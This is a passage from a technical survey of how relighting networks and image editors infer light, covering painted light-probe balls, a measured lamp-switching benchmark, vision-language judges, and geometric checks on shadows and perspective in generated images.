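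Interpolation tests how the light vectors are organised. The designers decoded points along a straight line between the light vectors of two photographs. Blending the photographs themselves would show both lights at once, each partly dimmed, because light is additive. In the decoded pictures, however, a single light appears to move across the scene. This suggests that the vectors are arranged so that neighbouring ones represent neighbouring lights, rather than being a list of 25 separate cases.

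Foggin and Smith measured the same effect in a similar network of their own. They took photographs seven frames apart in three time-lapse sequences and generated the halfway frame, either by blending the photographs or by interpolating the light vectors. They then measured the perceived difference from the real frame, where a lower score is better. Interpolating the vectors scored slightly better than blending for shadows on a clock (0.286 against 0.309) and indoor shadows (0.923 against 0.950), but slightly worse for a cycle of day and night (0.043 against 0.041). The shadows also did not move entirely smoothly.

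The most suggestive of these results is that lamps light up, and the study contains two versions of it. In one, the designers trained the network on pictures from StyLitGAN, which relights generated rooms by shifting StyleGAN's latent code. Given a brighter reference, the network turned up the bedside lamps. In one picture, StyLitGAN had added a lamp that wasn't in the original room, but the network did not. The training pictures included lamps that went on and off, so the network had examples to learn from.

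The other version, which used the network trained only on flash photographs, also switched on bedside lamps in StyleGAN pictures, although the room lights were off in all its training photographs. The designers add that the network had never seen a bedroom, but this seems to be a mistake, since Murmann and colleagues give statistics for the bedrooms in their dataset. A simpler explanation than the network having a concept of lamps is that it brightens pale, glowing regions more than their surroundings. One could test this by replacing the lamp with a pale vase of the same shape, or by checking whether nearby walls brighten as they would if lit from the lamp's position. The study shows examples but does not report how often the network succeeded.

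### Later networks with scene and light codes

LumiNet, the successor by Xing, Groh and colleagues, keeps the 2024 network's encoder unchanged but replaces the decoder with a diffusion model. The diffusion model receives the original photograph and the encoder's two codes, which are the scene features and the 16-number light vector. Its training data also included time-lapse photographs and about 1,000 generated rooms, each under seven lightings from StyLitGAN. When the researchers left out the StyLitGAN pictures, the model still learned general changes in illumination but no longer switched lamps on or off. So the codes learned from flash photographs were not enough for the new decoder to learn to switch them, which weakens the case that the original network had a general concept of lamps. When the researchers removed the codes instead, the model only shifted the average colour and lost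 detail. The codes therefore contain information that the diffusion model did not readily extract from the photograph.

LumiNet's errors on the Multi-Illumination test were slightly higher than those of the 2024 network, at 0.310 raw and 0.240 after correction, but people preferred it. When 31 participants ranked four systems on unfamiliar photographs, LumiNet's average rank for lighting quality was 1.30 and the older network's was 2.52. LumiNet missed lamps that were small or faced away from the camera, and failed to transfer strongly coloured light, such as the light in a karaoke room.

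In *Relighting as a Probe of Visual Priors via Augmented Latent Intrinsics*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added features from large pretrained vision networks to the scene features. They changed only the pretrained network to see which kind of information helps relighting.

| Added features | Error (lower is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.138 | 0.553 |
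| CLIP | 0.163 | 0.504 |
| DINOv2 | 0.169 | 0.482 |
| DINOv3 | 0.165 | 0.530 |
| MAE | 0.129 | 0.485 |
| RADIOv2.5 | 0.126 | 0.596 |

CLIP and the DINO networks are good at recognising what a picture shows, but adding their features made relighting worse than adding nothing. The researchers think this is because a network gets better at recognition by ignoring lighting and texture, which relighting needs, for example to move the highlight on a metal toaster. MAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, lowered the error but also lowered the structural similarity, so its results were mixed. Only RADIO, distilled from several vision networks, improved both measures.

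Pixel error was a poor guide to lighting quality for the full system, which uses RADIO. After colour correction, its error was 0.231, still higher than the 2024 network's 0.222. But when 23 people compared results side by side, it scored 0.93 for matching the reference lighting, while the older network scored 0.13. The older network scored slightly higher for preserving the identity of the scene, 0.68 to 0.63. Xing, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system still confuses surface colour with illumination, and that it generates shadows from patterns learned in training instead of deriving them from explicit geometry.

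Foggin and Smith started from a different encoder, CroCo, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of a photograph using a second view of the same scene. Since the two views often differ in lighting, they reasoned that CroCo must already have learned something about light. Their network, CroCoDiLight, splits CroCo's activations into one light vector for the whole image and a scene code for each patch. They trained it on 57,000 image pairs, about a hundredth of the data used to train CroCo. With the pretrained encoder, its albedo maps disagreed with human lightness judgements on 15.4% of the pairs judged. The disagreement was 27.7% for the same architecture trained from scratch and 19.1% for a simpler one also trained from scratch.

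Whereas the 2024 network obtains albedo by switching the light vector off, CroCoDiLight needs a further network. Foggin and Smith trained this network, on computer graphics with known albedos, to replace the light vector with one that makes the decoder draw an albedo map. Albedo here amounts to the appearance of the scene under one special light. They describe their light vector as working in image space, without 3D reasoning, because the paired photographs always share a viewpoint. They attribute the difficulty of reproducing sharp shadows to the use of a single vector. Some such bottleneck is necessary to separate light from scene, so the constraint that allows the separation also makes the shadows less accurate.

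Other recent systems bring back explicit control over the light. In *GenLit* (Bharadwaj, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the user sets the position of a point light and a video generator shows the change in a short video of the motionless scene. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Latent Proxies for Controllable Single-Image Relighting* that purely latent methods give unreliable control over the direction, strength and colour of light. Their system, LightCtrl, receives the desired change in these quantities directly and includes a small network that estimates albedo, normals, roughness and metallicity. Only a small part of its training data has labels for these properties. On Multi-Illumination photographs, LightCtrl beat LumiNet on one measure of pixel agreement, 18.3 decibels to 17.2, but had a larger root-mean-square error, 0.167 to 0.139. LightCtrl pools its estimated maps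 over the whole image into a single list of numbers before passing them to the diffusion model, so the model still has to infer from the photograph where each surface lies.

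## Measuring what editors infer about light from the images they produce

The relighting networks described so far learned from photographs chosen to isolate the effect of light, while a general-purpose image editor learns from much more varied examples. People without access to the editor's weights can still ask it for an edit whose correct result they know. Researchers have done this by having the editor add a ball to a photograph. The shading on the ball shows where the light would have to be. They have also had the editor turn on a lamp in a photograph of a room that they had photographed with the lamp on too.

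### Reading light from a ball

A ball makes a good light probe because its outline reveals its whole shape. If x and y give a point's position relative to the centre of the ball's image, measured in radii, the surface normal there is

N = (x, y, √(1 − x² − y²))

Half a radius to the right of the ball's centre, the surface normal is N = (0.5, 0, 0.87), which tilts 30 degrees away from the camera. One picture of a matte ball therefore shows how bright a surface would look at every orientation that faces the camera.

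Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied this to DALL·E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI. For each ball in an image, Farid fitted

pixel value = a + b · N + five finer terms

The number a represents light that arrives evenly from all sides, and the vector b points towards the main light. The finer terms capture more complicated patterns, such as light from two opposite sides. There are nine unknown coefficients in total, and an image of a ball provides thousands of pixels for estimating them.

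Farid generated 50 images of a concrete sphere in a garden and collected 50 photographs of the same subject. The typical coefficients of the two sets agreed well, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect correlation). But a generator could learn what garden light is usually like without keeping the light consistent within any one image, so Farid also generated ten images, each with several grey spheres on the ground. Distant light, such as sunlight, should fall on all the spheres in an image alike, but their coefficients agreed less closely, with an R² of 0.54 for a, 0.69 for b and 0.65 for the finer terms. Some of the mismatch in a may have arisen because the spheres were different shades of grey.

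*DiffusionLight* (Phongthawee, Chinchuthakun and colleagues, 2023) estimates the light in a photograph so that artists can add virtual objects to it. The method gives Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available diffusion model, the photograph with a circular mask and a depth map, and has it paint a chrome ball in the circle. A chrome ball reflects almost the whole room, including the part behind the camera, so the model has to fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show.

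The first results were unreliable. The starting noise largely determined what kind of ball appeared, and some noise patterns produced a disco ball in every photograph. But the average of many balls matched the real light fairly well, so the researchers had the model paint 30 balls, took the median of each pixel, and started another round from this median ball. They also trained a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small addition to a network's weight matrices that leaves the original weights fixed. With it, the model could paint the ball at darker exposures, which show how bright the lamps and windows are.

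To score the estimated light, they used it to light a virtual matte ball and measured the angle between the ball's colours and the correct ones. On indoor photographs, the error was 5.87 degrees for the unmodified model, 3.58 with averaging alone, and 2.14 with both averaging and the LoRA. Because averaging adds no knowledge from outside the model, Stable Diffusion XL must have been able to infer a good deal about the light, even though a single image did not show this reliably. A test that takes one image per scene may therefore underrate a model.

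Later versions made the method faster and more detailed. *DiffusionLight-Turbo* (Chinchuthakun, Phongthawee and colleagues, 2025) cut the time from about 30 minutes to 30 seconds by training a second LoRA to paint the averaged ball directly. It uses this LoRA only in the early denoising steps, when broad features such as lighting take shape. A single ball in the middle of the picture cannot show that a room is darker under the desk than on top of it. Tong, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *Spatiotemporally Consistent Indoor Lighting Estimation with Diffusion Priors*, trained a model to paint several balls at once, which reduced the colour error for a matte ball in real rooms from 7.51 to 5.45 degrees. But they retrained all the weights on rendered rooms with known light, so the gain is not evidence about what the original model had inferred.

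### Sixteen models and a grey ball

In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) used the painted ball as a test with a measured answer. They covered the real grey and chrome balls in the Multi-Illumination photographs with flat grey discs and asked 16 models to paint matte grey spheres there. Some of the models are general image editors, and others are inpainting models, which fill in a masked part of a picture. After removing unsuitable photographs, the researchers had 23,023 from 1,006 rooms.

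The true light direction comes from the highlight on the real grey ball, which is slightly glossy. At the highlight, the ball's surface faces halfway between the camera and the light, so if the surface there is tilted 25 degrees from the camera direction, the light is 50 degrees from it. Painted balls often have no clear highlight, so for these a program renders a ball lit by one distant light plus some even background light, then adjusts the light and material until the render matches the painted ball. Giroux and colleagues kept only the light direction from this fit. A model's error on a photograph is the angle between the fitted direction and the true one.

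They checked the fitting program on rendered balls with known lighting, where its median error was 2.55 degrees. On photographs of the real grey balls, its answers differed from those of the highlight method by a median of 9.35 degrees, which they regard as an upper limit on the measurement error. A person who marked the light direction by hand on a smaller sample did about as well as the program.

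The table gives the median errors of eight of the models.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Median error in light direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8.1 | 34.8° |
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 11.9 | 11.4° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 17.1 | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17.4 | 28.2° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6.2 | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32.2 | 15.8° |
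| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 3.9 | 16.7° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9.1 | 15.7° |

The best median is so close to the possible measurement error that FLUX.1 Fill and Z-Image Turbo may be more accurate than the table shows. Google's Nano Banana 1 and 2 were slightly less accurate than these two. In earlier experiments with real objects, people noticed incorrect lighting only when its direction was off by about 30 to 40 degrees, so most viewers would probably not notice most of these errors.

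The figures cover only usable balls, because a second program discarded any that were misshapen, cut off or not properly shaded. The share of usable balls varied greatly between models. In a trial on part of the data, 98.9% of Z-Image Turbo's attempts were usable, compared with only 34.3% for Qwen-Image-Edit, which often put the balls in the wrong place. Models with fewer usable balls also tended to have larger errors on those that remained, so their lighting might look even worse if the discarded balls were counted.

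### The pull towards frontal light

Accuracy depended strongly on where the light came from. Leaving out the three worst models, Giroux and colleagues found typical errors of 11.5 degrees for light from the front, 11.9 from above, 22.7 from the left, 20.0 from the right, and 41.9 from above and behind the ball. Light from above and behind leaves most of the visible side of the ball in shade, which may make its direction harder to measure as well as harder to paint.

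The models systematically painted the light too far towards the front. In straight-line fits to each model's results, the true sideways angle was typically 1.79 times the painted one. If a model painted light from 30 degrees to the side, the real light tended to come from about 54 degrees. For the two most accurate models, the factor was about 1.4. Several models, including Nano Banana 2, followed the light quite well up to about 30 degrees on either side and then hardly moved it any further.

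A likely reason is that photographers usually place their subjects so that the light comes from behind the camera, as Farid notes. A model that cannot determine the light's direction well can default to the one most common in photographs. Frontally lit scenes are therefore weak evidence of physical inference, since a model that always painted frontal light would do well on them. Side-lit scenes are stronger evidence because such a model would miss the light's direction by much more than 20 degrees, so most of the models must have taken some information about the light from the photograph.

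Farid also found that the finer term for light along the front-back axis averaged 0.09 in DALL·E 2's images but −0.13 in photographs. This result calls for caution because, as Giroux and colleagues point out, a camera sees only half of a ball. On that half, the terms of Farid's equation overlap, and a slight gloss or texture can shift brightness from one term to another. Farid measured photographs in the same way, so the overlap alone would not create the difference, but a difference in surface finish between generated and real spheres could.

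### Matching the surroundings or working out the light

A model could achieve a low colour error by matching the ball to nearby pixels, without working out where the light is, but this would not put the ball's bright side in the right place. All 16 models had median colour errors below 6, on a scale where differences become noticeable at around 3. Hunyuan 2.1 scored below 3, although its error in light direction was 28.2 degrees.

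To test whether the models infer the lighting of the whole room, Giroux and colleagues used both painted balls. The real balls stand in different places, so light reaches them from somewhat different directions. The researchers measured the angle between the two light directions in each edited image and subtracted the angle between the real ones. The median difference was within 5 degrees of zero for 12 of the 16 models and within 14 degrees for all of them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 varied the light's direction between the balls 13.3 degrees too much, and Stable Diffusion 2 varied it 7.3 degrees too little.

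Giroux and colleagues conclude that most models infer how light varies across a room, but the medians alone don't establish this. A model that gave the two balls a typical difference regardless of the photograph could also have a median near zero. Both light directions could be wrong by the same amount without affecting the score. A stronger test would check whether the painted difference is larger in rooms where the real one is larger.

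The researchers tested 55 rooms with four prompts, ranging from "two grey spheres" to a full description of matte shading that responds to the light in the scene, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The models seem to match the light without being instructed to.

Specifying the sphere's albedo, or how reflective it should be, also did not significantly change how bright the models made it. Giroux and colleagues therefore could not measure light intensity, since a bright ball might mean strong light or pale paint. They see the weak response as a sign that the models struggle to separate light from albedo. It could also be that the models do not connect words for reflectance with how bright the ball should be. Asking for a ball made of coal or chalk would help to distinguish these explanations.

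### Newer models were not better

Giroux and colleagues found that newer models were not clearly more accurate. The most accurate model, FLUX.1 Fill, came out in November 2024, and the three later FLUX.2 models in the table did worse. Stable Diffusion 2 improved on an earlier version, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the worst of all. Size also made little difference, as FLUX.2 dev has more than eight times as many parameters as FLUX.2 klein 4B but was only 0.9 degrees more accurate.

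To check the fitting program, the researchers also compared the brightness patterns on the painted and real balls directly, without estimating a light direction. FLUX.1 Fill, Z-Image Turbo and the Nano Banana models again did best, so the ranking does not seem to depend on the program.

They attribute this to developers not training for accurate lighting, which emerges to varying degrees as a by-product of other training. This fits the human results, because errors that few people notice are unlikely to affect which pictures people prefer. But the comparison over time mixes different kinds of model. FLUX.1 Fill was built to fill in masked regions, which is the task used in the test, while its successors are general editors. Across the whole set, the two kinds of model had similar typical errors (17.4 degrees for inpainting and 15.7 for editing), so the difference in purpose may not matter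 much.

The photographs also limit the result, because they all show indoor scenes with one dominant light and none is lit fully from behind. The dataset dates from 2019, so some models' training data may include photographs of its rooms with the real balls in them.

### Comparing a lamp edit with a real photograph

In the painted-ball test, the model gets an image of a lit room and has to infer the light. The lamp benchmark by Küchler and colleagues reverses this by showing the editor a lamp and testing whether it can predict what the lamp's light would do. The researchers photographed each room at nine exposures with the lamp off and nine with it on, and repeated each series to reduce noise. They then merged the exposures into high-dynamic-range (HDR) images, which record the amount of light even in very bright and very dark places.

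The score has to ignore the editor's choice of lamp brightness and exposure. At each pixel, let L be the light that the real lamp adds:

on = off + L

An editor that places the light correctly, but makes these choices differently, produces

edited = C × L + K × off

C is the relative brightness of the editor's lamp, and K is the change in exposure. Both are the same at every pixel, although each colour channel can have its own C and K, which allows for coloured lamps and changes of white balance. Dividing by the "off" photograph gives a ratio image. The true ratio is

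R = on / off = 1 + L / off

and the edited one is

edited / off = C × (L / off) + K = C × R + (K − C)

The edited ratio is therefore the true ratio multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. On matte surfaces, the division also removes albedo, which multiplies the light equally whether the lamp is on or off, so a dark stripe in the wallpaper disappears from the ratio image but a shadow cast by the lamp remains.

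To remove the two constants, Küchler and colleagues subtract the median ratio from each pixel's ratio, which cancels the shift. They then divide by the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the ratios from their median), which cancels C. Suppose the editor makes the lamp half as bright (C = 0.5) and raises the exposure by 10% (K = 1.1).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 (in shadow) |
|---|---|---|---|
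| Value with the lamp off | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Light added by the real lamp | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| True ratio | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Edited value | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Edited ratio | 1.6 | 1.225 | 1.1 |
| Standardised true ratio | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Standardised edited ratio | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The true ratios have a median of 1.25 and a median absolute deviation of 0.25, so the first ratio, 2, becomes (2 − 1.25)/0.25 = 3. The edited ratios have a median of 1.225 and a median absolute deviation of 0.125, so the first edited ratio, 1.6, becomes (1.6 − 1.225)/0.125, which is also 3. The editor's score is the average difference between the standardised values, which here is 0. If the editor had given the first pixel only half its share of the lamp's light, the ratio there would have been 1.35 and the standardised value 1. The average error over the three pixels would have been 2/3.

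A second measure compares how quickly the ratio changes from pixel to pixel, leaving out the sharpest edges. It tests whether the light fades smoothly with distance and surface angle. The constant shift cancels here too, because it is the same for neighbouring pixels.

Common measures of image quality do poorly at this task. On the standard measure of pixel agreement, where higher is better, an unchanged photograph with the lamp still off scored 21.2 decibels, while Nano Banana Pro's attempt to switch the lamp on scored 20.1. On the ratio measure, the unchanged photograph had a much larger error than Nano Banana Pro's edit, 39.9 against 0.8.

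Because of the invariance, an editor that dims the lamp instead of switching it off as asked would lose no points, although Küchler and colleagues saw none do this. The derivation also assumes a single exposure change for the whole picture, so an editor that brightens only the dark corners, as some phone cameras do, would lose points even if it handled the lamp perfectly.

### How six editors handled the lamp

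The table gives the ratio error for each editor. The researchers based their main ranking on each editor's best 80% of images.

| Editor | Switching on, best 80% | Switching on, all images | Switching off, best 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.24 | 1.79 | 0.98 |
| Flux 2 Max | 1.57 | 2.19 | 1.30 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 1.75 | 2.64 | 2.14 |
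| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 3.01 | 1.89 |

Küchler and colleagues dropped the worst 20% of images to exclude cases where an editor misunderstood the request, for example by switching on a different lamp. A few such cases can greatly raise an average. OmniGen2, which they left out of the main comparison because it misunderstood too often, had an average error of 512 over all images but only 3.4 over its best 90%. But all six editors in the table carried out the request in well over 80% of images, so the cut also removes some real lighting mistakes. Including every image raises Nano Banana Pro's error by about half but doesn't change the order of the editors. The trimmed score measures an editor's accuracy on its best 80% of images, so the full set is more useful for judging how often it fails badly.

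The researchers also divided each picture into six bands according to how much of the lamp's light arrived there. The brightest band received between 16% and 100% of the strongest lamp light. A surface four times as far from the lamp as the most strongly lit one, with the same orientation and material, would receive about 6% and so fall in a darker band. For every editor, the ratio error grew steadily from the brightest band to the darkest. The researchers suggest that mistakes accumulate as light travels further and bounces more often. Part of the growth could come from the scoring, which standardises each band separately, so the same amount of noise counts for more where the lamp adds little. The measure of gradual change was also best near the lamp but then stayed roughly level, which they take to mean that most editors handle the fading of light well.

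The editors also differed in how well they handled materials. When they switched the lamp on, the gap between them was widest for mirrors and narrowest for the highlights that the lamp creates. These results cannot show which effects are hardest, because a missing highlight removes a lot of light from the picture and so lowers the score much more than a missing shadow, which adds only a little light. An editor could therefore score well with some of its shadows missing, even though shadows depend most directly on the positions and shapes of objects.

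In other experiments, replacing the round bulb with a lamp that had a shade, bars or a basket, which send out light in uneven patterns, raised Nano Banana Pro's error from 1.2 to between 2.2 and 3.6 for switching the lamp on. Its error for switching the lamp off did not rise, because the pattern was already visible in the photograph. In one room, every editor could remove the lamp's highlight from the floor, but none could give it the right position and shape when switching the lamp on.

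Scenes with two lamps test whether an editor adds light correctly, because switching the lamps on one after the other should give the same result as switching both on at once. Nano Banana Pro's error was 0.74 when it switched on both lamps in one edit and 1.31 when it used two edits. An editor that works from its own previous image carries earlier mistakes into the next edit, unlike a renderer with an explicit scene model.

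### Inferring hidden light and simulating a visible lamp

In both the lamp study and the painted-ball study, the worst model's error is about three times the best one's, although the lamp results look more encouraging. Giroux and colleagues found little progress among models released over about four years. The six lamp editors all came out between late 2025 and February 2026, so differences among them do not show whether editors in general are getting better at light.

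The lamp test became possible only after editors got better at leaving the rest of a picture unchanged. Küchler and colleagues note that older editors often shifted objects or altered parts of the picture they weren't asked to change, which makes a pixel-by-pixel comparison meaningless. An editor can get much better at preserving a room without getting any better at inferring where its light comes from.

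The tasks also differ in what they require. To paint the ball, the editor has to infer the direction of a light that is often outside the picture from shading and shadows. Once it has the direction, shading the ball is easy. With the lamp, the light's position is easy to find because the bulb and its stand are in view, but the editor has to work out how the light reaches every surface in the room, including those behind other objects. To switch the lamp off, it has to remove light that the photograph already shows. An editor that used one accurate scene model for everything should do well at all of these tasks, but one that had learned each task separately could be good at one and poor at another.

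Both studies tested Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2 dev. With the lamp, Nano Banana 2's error was about half that of FLUX.2 dev. It also did well on the balls, but its lead over FLUX.2 dev was small, and FLUX.1 Fill and Z-Image Turbo, which were not in the lamp test, did better than both. Two shared models are too few to show whether editors that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. Measurement error may also hide differences between the best models on the balls.

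### Vision-language models as judges of light

Measured photographs are slow to produce, and each pair in the lamp benchmark took about five minutes to capture and process. Many researchers instead use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to judge whether an edit looks right. Küchler and colleagues showed two of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, a real photograph with the lamp on next to an edited one, and asked which had the more realistic lighting. Random guessing would pick the real photograph 50% of the time.

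| Editor (best first, by measured error) | Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the real photograph | GPT-5.5 chose the real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| Flux 2 Max | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| Flux 2 Dev | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 65.9% | 67.6% |

A good judge should find the real photograph more easily as the edits get worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better at picking out the real photograph against edits by GPT Image 1.5, which had the largest errors when switching a light on, than against edits by Nano Banana Pro, which had the smallest. Both judges preferred Flux 2 Max's images to the real photographs about three times out of four. An earlier benchmark, PICABench, used vision-language models as judges and ranked GPT Image 1.5 first in most categories.

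Across 970 choices between two edited images, 19 participants picked the one with the lower ratio error 70% of the time when the edit switched a light on and 69% when it switched a light off. This rose to around 80% for the pairs whose errors differed most.

A test of shadows points to the same weakness. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, used 458 photographed scenes in which they could remove an object's shadow, or mirror the object and its shadow so that the shadow no longer fitted the light. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified whether a visible shadow fell to the left or right 92% of the time, but it chose the correct image over a mirrored one only 63% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The other 20 vision-language models did little or no better than chance at choosing the correct image. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help,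 but their answers improved when an image editor first drew the missing shadow and the vision-language model then described the edited image. The editor's picture thus contained information about the light that the vision-language model had not inferred on its own.

More recent models still give poor advice about where to put a lamp. Chen (2026), in *Where Should the Lamp Go?*, gave several of them rendered images of faces lit by a single lamp and asked how to move the lamp for a better portrait. A purpose-built system achieved 96% of the possible improvement, compared with 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Chen defined improvement by people's preferences, so the task also depends on taste, and the low scores do not come only from misreading the light.

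These weaknesses matter for judging newer editors. The newest editor in either benchmark is Nano Banana 2, from February 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT Image 1.5. *Dior* (2026), a study of relighting guided by coloured strokes, includes the newer GPT-Image-2 in its comparison, but it uses GPT-5.2 to judge the results for everyday photographs. A high score from GPT-5.2 may only mean the picture looks plausible. Running the newer editors on the measured lamp pairs would show whether their light is also accurate.

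## Testing shadows, perspective, reflections and support in edited images

Researchers could score the painted balls and the lamp edits only for rooms where they had measured the light. Shadows, perspective and reflections also follow geometric rules that anyone can check in the picture without measuring the room.

### Three rules about lines

A camera with focal length f images a point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z at

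(fX/Z, fY/Z)

Three useful rules follow from this equation, as Farid (2022) explains in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*.

**Parallel lines share a vanishing point.** A line through (X, Y, Z) with direction (a, b, c) contains the points (X + ta, Y + tb, Z + tc). As t grows, the image of the point approaches (fa/c, fb/c), which does not depend on where the line started, so all lines with the same direction converge on the same image point. If the long edges of a kitchen counter are parallel to one set of floor tile edges, both sets must converge on the same point. Lines that do not recede from the camera (c = 0) stay parallel in the picture.

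**Shadow lines meet at the light.** A point on a shadow, the point that casts it and the light lie on one straight line in the scene. A lens without distortion keeps straight lines straight, so a line through the two points in the picture must also pass through the image of the light, which may lie outside the frame. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent shadows*, point out that this holds for any object, any surface and any distance to the light. If the light is behind the camera, the lines still meet, but beyond the shadows instead of beyond the objects.

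**Reflection lines converge.** The lines that join points on an object to their reflections in a flat mirror are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they are parallel and share a vanishing point.

### A shadow check on squared paper

Suppose a picture shows three posts on a floor and the shadows a lamp casts from them. A grid laid over the picture gives each position as (squares across, squares up).

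| Post | Shadow tip | Top of post | Line through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (2, 4) | y = 2x |
| B | (9, 2) | (7, 6) | y = 20 − 2x |
| C | (6, 1) | (5, 4) | y = 19 − 3x |

The lines for posts A and B meet where 2x = 20 − 2x, at (5, 10). Two lines almost always meet somewhere, so the test is whether the line for post C passes through the same point. At a height of 10 squares, that line is at x = 3, two squares too far left. No single lamp could cast all three shadows, but we can't tell from this check which one is wrong. If the shadows of A and B are right, the tip of post C's shadow should lie on the vertical line x = 5.

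Tips at (5, 1) and (5, 2) would both pass, so the rule tests a shadow's direction but not its length. The meeting point gives only the lamp's position in the picture, and infinitely many positions in the room would match it. An image can therefore pass even if its shadows are wrong for the room it shows.

It is often unclear which point on an object casts a given point of shadow. Kee and colleagues therefore replace each line with a wedge that covers all the plausible points. Each edge of the wedge gives an inequality,

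n · x − n · p ≥ 0

where x is the unknown position of the light in the picture, p is a point on the edge, and n is perpendicular to the edge and points into the wedge. A program then searches for a position that satisfies every inequality. Kee and colleagues found one for a 1969 photograph of the moon landing whose shadows conspiracy theorists had called impossible. The method assumes a single light, so a genuine photograph of a room with two lamps could fail.

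### Early generators and the classifiers that caught them

Farid applied these rules to DALL·E 2 in 2022. The generator kept the geometry consistent within one surface but not across the scene. In each of 25 generated kitchens, the lines between the floor tiles converged to within a few pixels, but the counter's vanishing point did not fit the floor's. In 25 pictures of three cubes in sunlight, the shadows were never consistent with a single light source. The reflection was obviously wrong in 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur.

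Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for such errors in hundreds of thousands of images. They used a model to caption photographs of rooms and streets, then used four generators, including Kandinsky 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, to make images from the captions. They trained three classifiers to tell Kandinsky's images from photographs without access to the pixels. The first received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, the second only the straight line segments, and the third only a map of how each pixel's line of sight is oriented relative to the horizon and the vertical.

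The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random generated image a higher "generated" score than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. The three geometric classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. To check that these classifiers were not relying on other flaws in generated images, the researchers also trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and selected images on which it did no better than chance. The geometric classifiers still scored up to 0.84 on those images. They also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but did poorly on images from DeepFloyd.

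These scores show that generated images differed geometrically from photographs, but a difference is not always an error. A generator whose images had fewer long lines than photographs would be detectable even if its perspective were perfect. Simple statistics alone, such as the number of lines and shadows, gave AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75. Sarkar and colleagues respond with heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifiers, which often highlight shadows pointing in conflicting directions or distorted ceilings. The heat maps support their view that the classifiers detected real errors, but they are examples and do not show what share of the detections came from such errors.

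Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on image models from 2025 or 2026. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows generated buildings whose parallel edges don't converge on a common vanishing point, including images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6.1. These are selected examples from older models, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for current ones. Sarkar and colleagues also speculated that accurate geometry would require new network designs, not just more data, but a recent test of perspective in a general-purpose editor makes that less likely.

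### Painting a checkerboard on the floor

Rückerl (2026), in *The Camera Inside the Editor*, asked editors to cover the floor of a room with a checkerboard. The painted tiles reveal which camera the editor assumed. Measure the vanishing points v₁ and v₂ of the two sets of tile edges from the image centre. The two sets then run in the directions (v₁, f) and (v₂, f). Because the edges of a square tile are perpendicular,

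v₁ · v₂ + f² = 0

If the vanishing points are at (−1200, 300) and (900, 300) pixels, then f² = 1,080,000 − 90,000 = 990,000 and the focal length is about 995 pixels. The horizon passes through both points, 300 pixels above the centre, so the camera points downwards by arctan(300/995), or about 17 degrees.

Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 painted tiled floors into 120 computer-generated views with known cameras. The tile edges pointed at their vanishing points with a median error of 0.26 degrees, compared with 0.11 degrees for a checkerboard drawn by a renderer. The camera implied by the tiles differed from the true one by 0.8 degrees in upward or downward tilt and 6% in focal length. Accuracy was not measurably worse when the original floor was plain grey, so the editor was not simply following the lines of existing floorboards.

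Rückerl also varied the camera's focal length and measured how closely the focal length implied by the painted board followed it. When the true focal length rose by 10%, the implied one rose by about 8% for Qwen, 4% for FLUX.1 Kontext and 3% for LongCat-Image-Edit. Qwen's boards drifted towards the perspective of a lens of about 30 mm, which is roughly what the models paint when they have no scene to follow. Like the pull towards frontal light in the painted balls, this makes some photographs weak evidence, because a model could match a photograph taken with a 30 mm lens just by painting its default perspective.

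The board tests whether one new surface fits the room, but not whether several new objects fit each other, which DALL·E 2 got wrong. Qwen was also less accurate on real photographs. When Rückerl rotated the photographs, Qwen's median error in estimating the rotation was 3 degrees.

### Yes-or-no questions about edited photographs

Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *PICABench*, test editors on 900 everyday edits, such as adding or removing an object. The benchmark has three categories:

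- **Optics:** shadows and other light propagation, reflection, refraction, and the effects of light sources
- **Mechanics:** deformation, and causality, which includes what should happen when an object loses its support
- **State transition:** changes to the whole scene, such as the season, and local changes, such as melting

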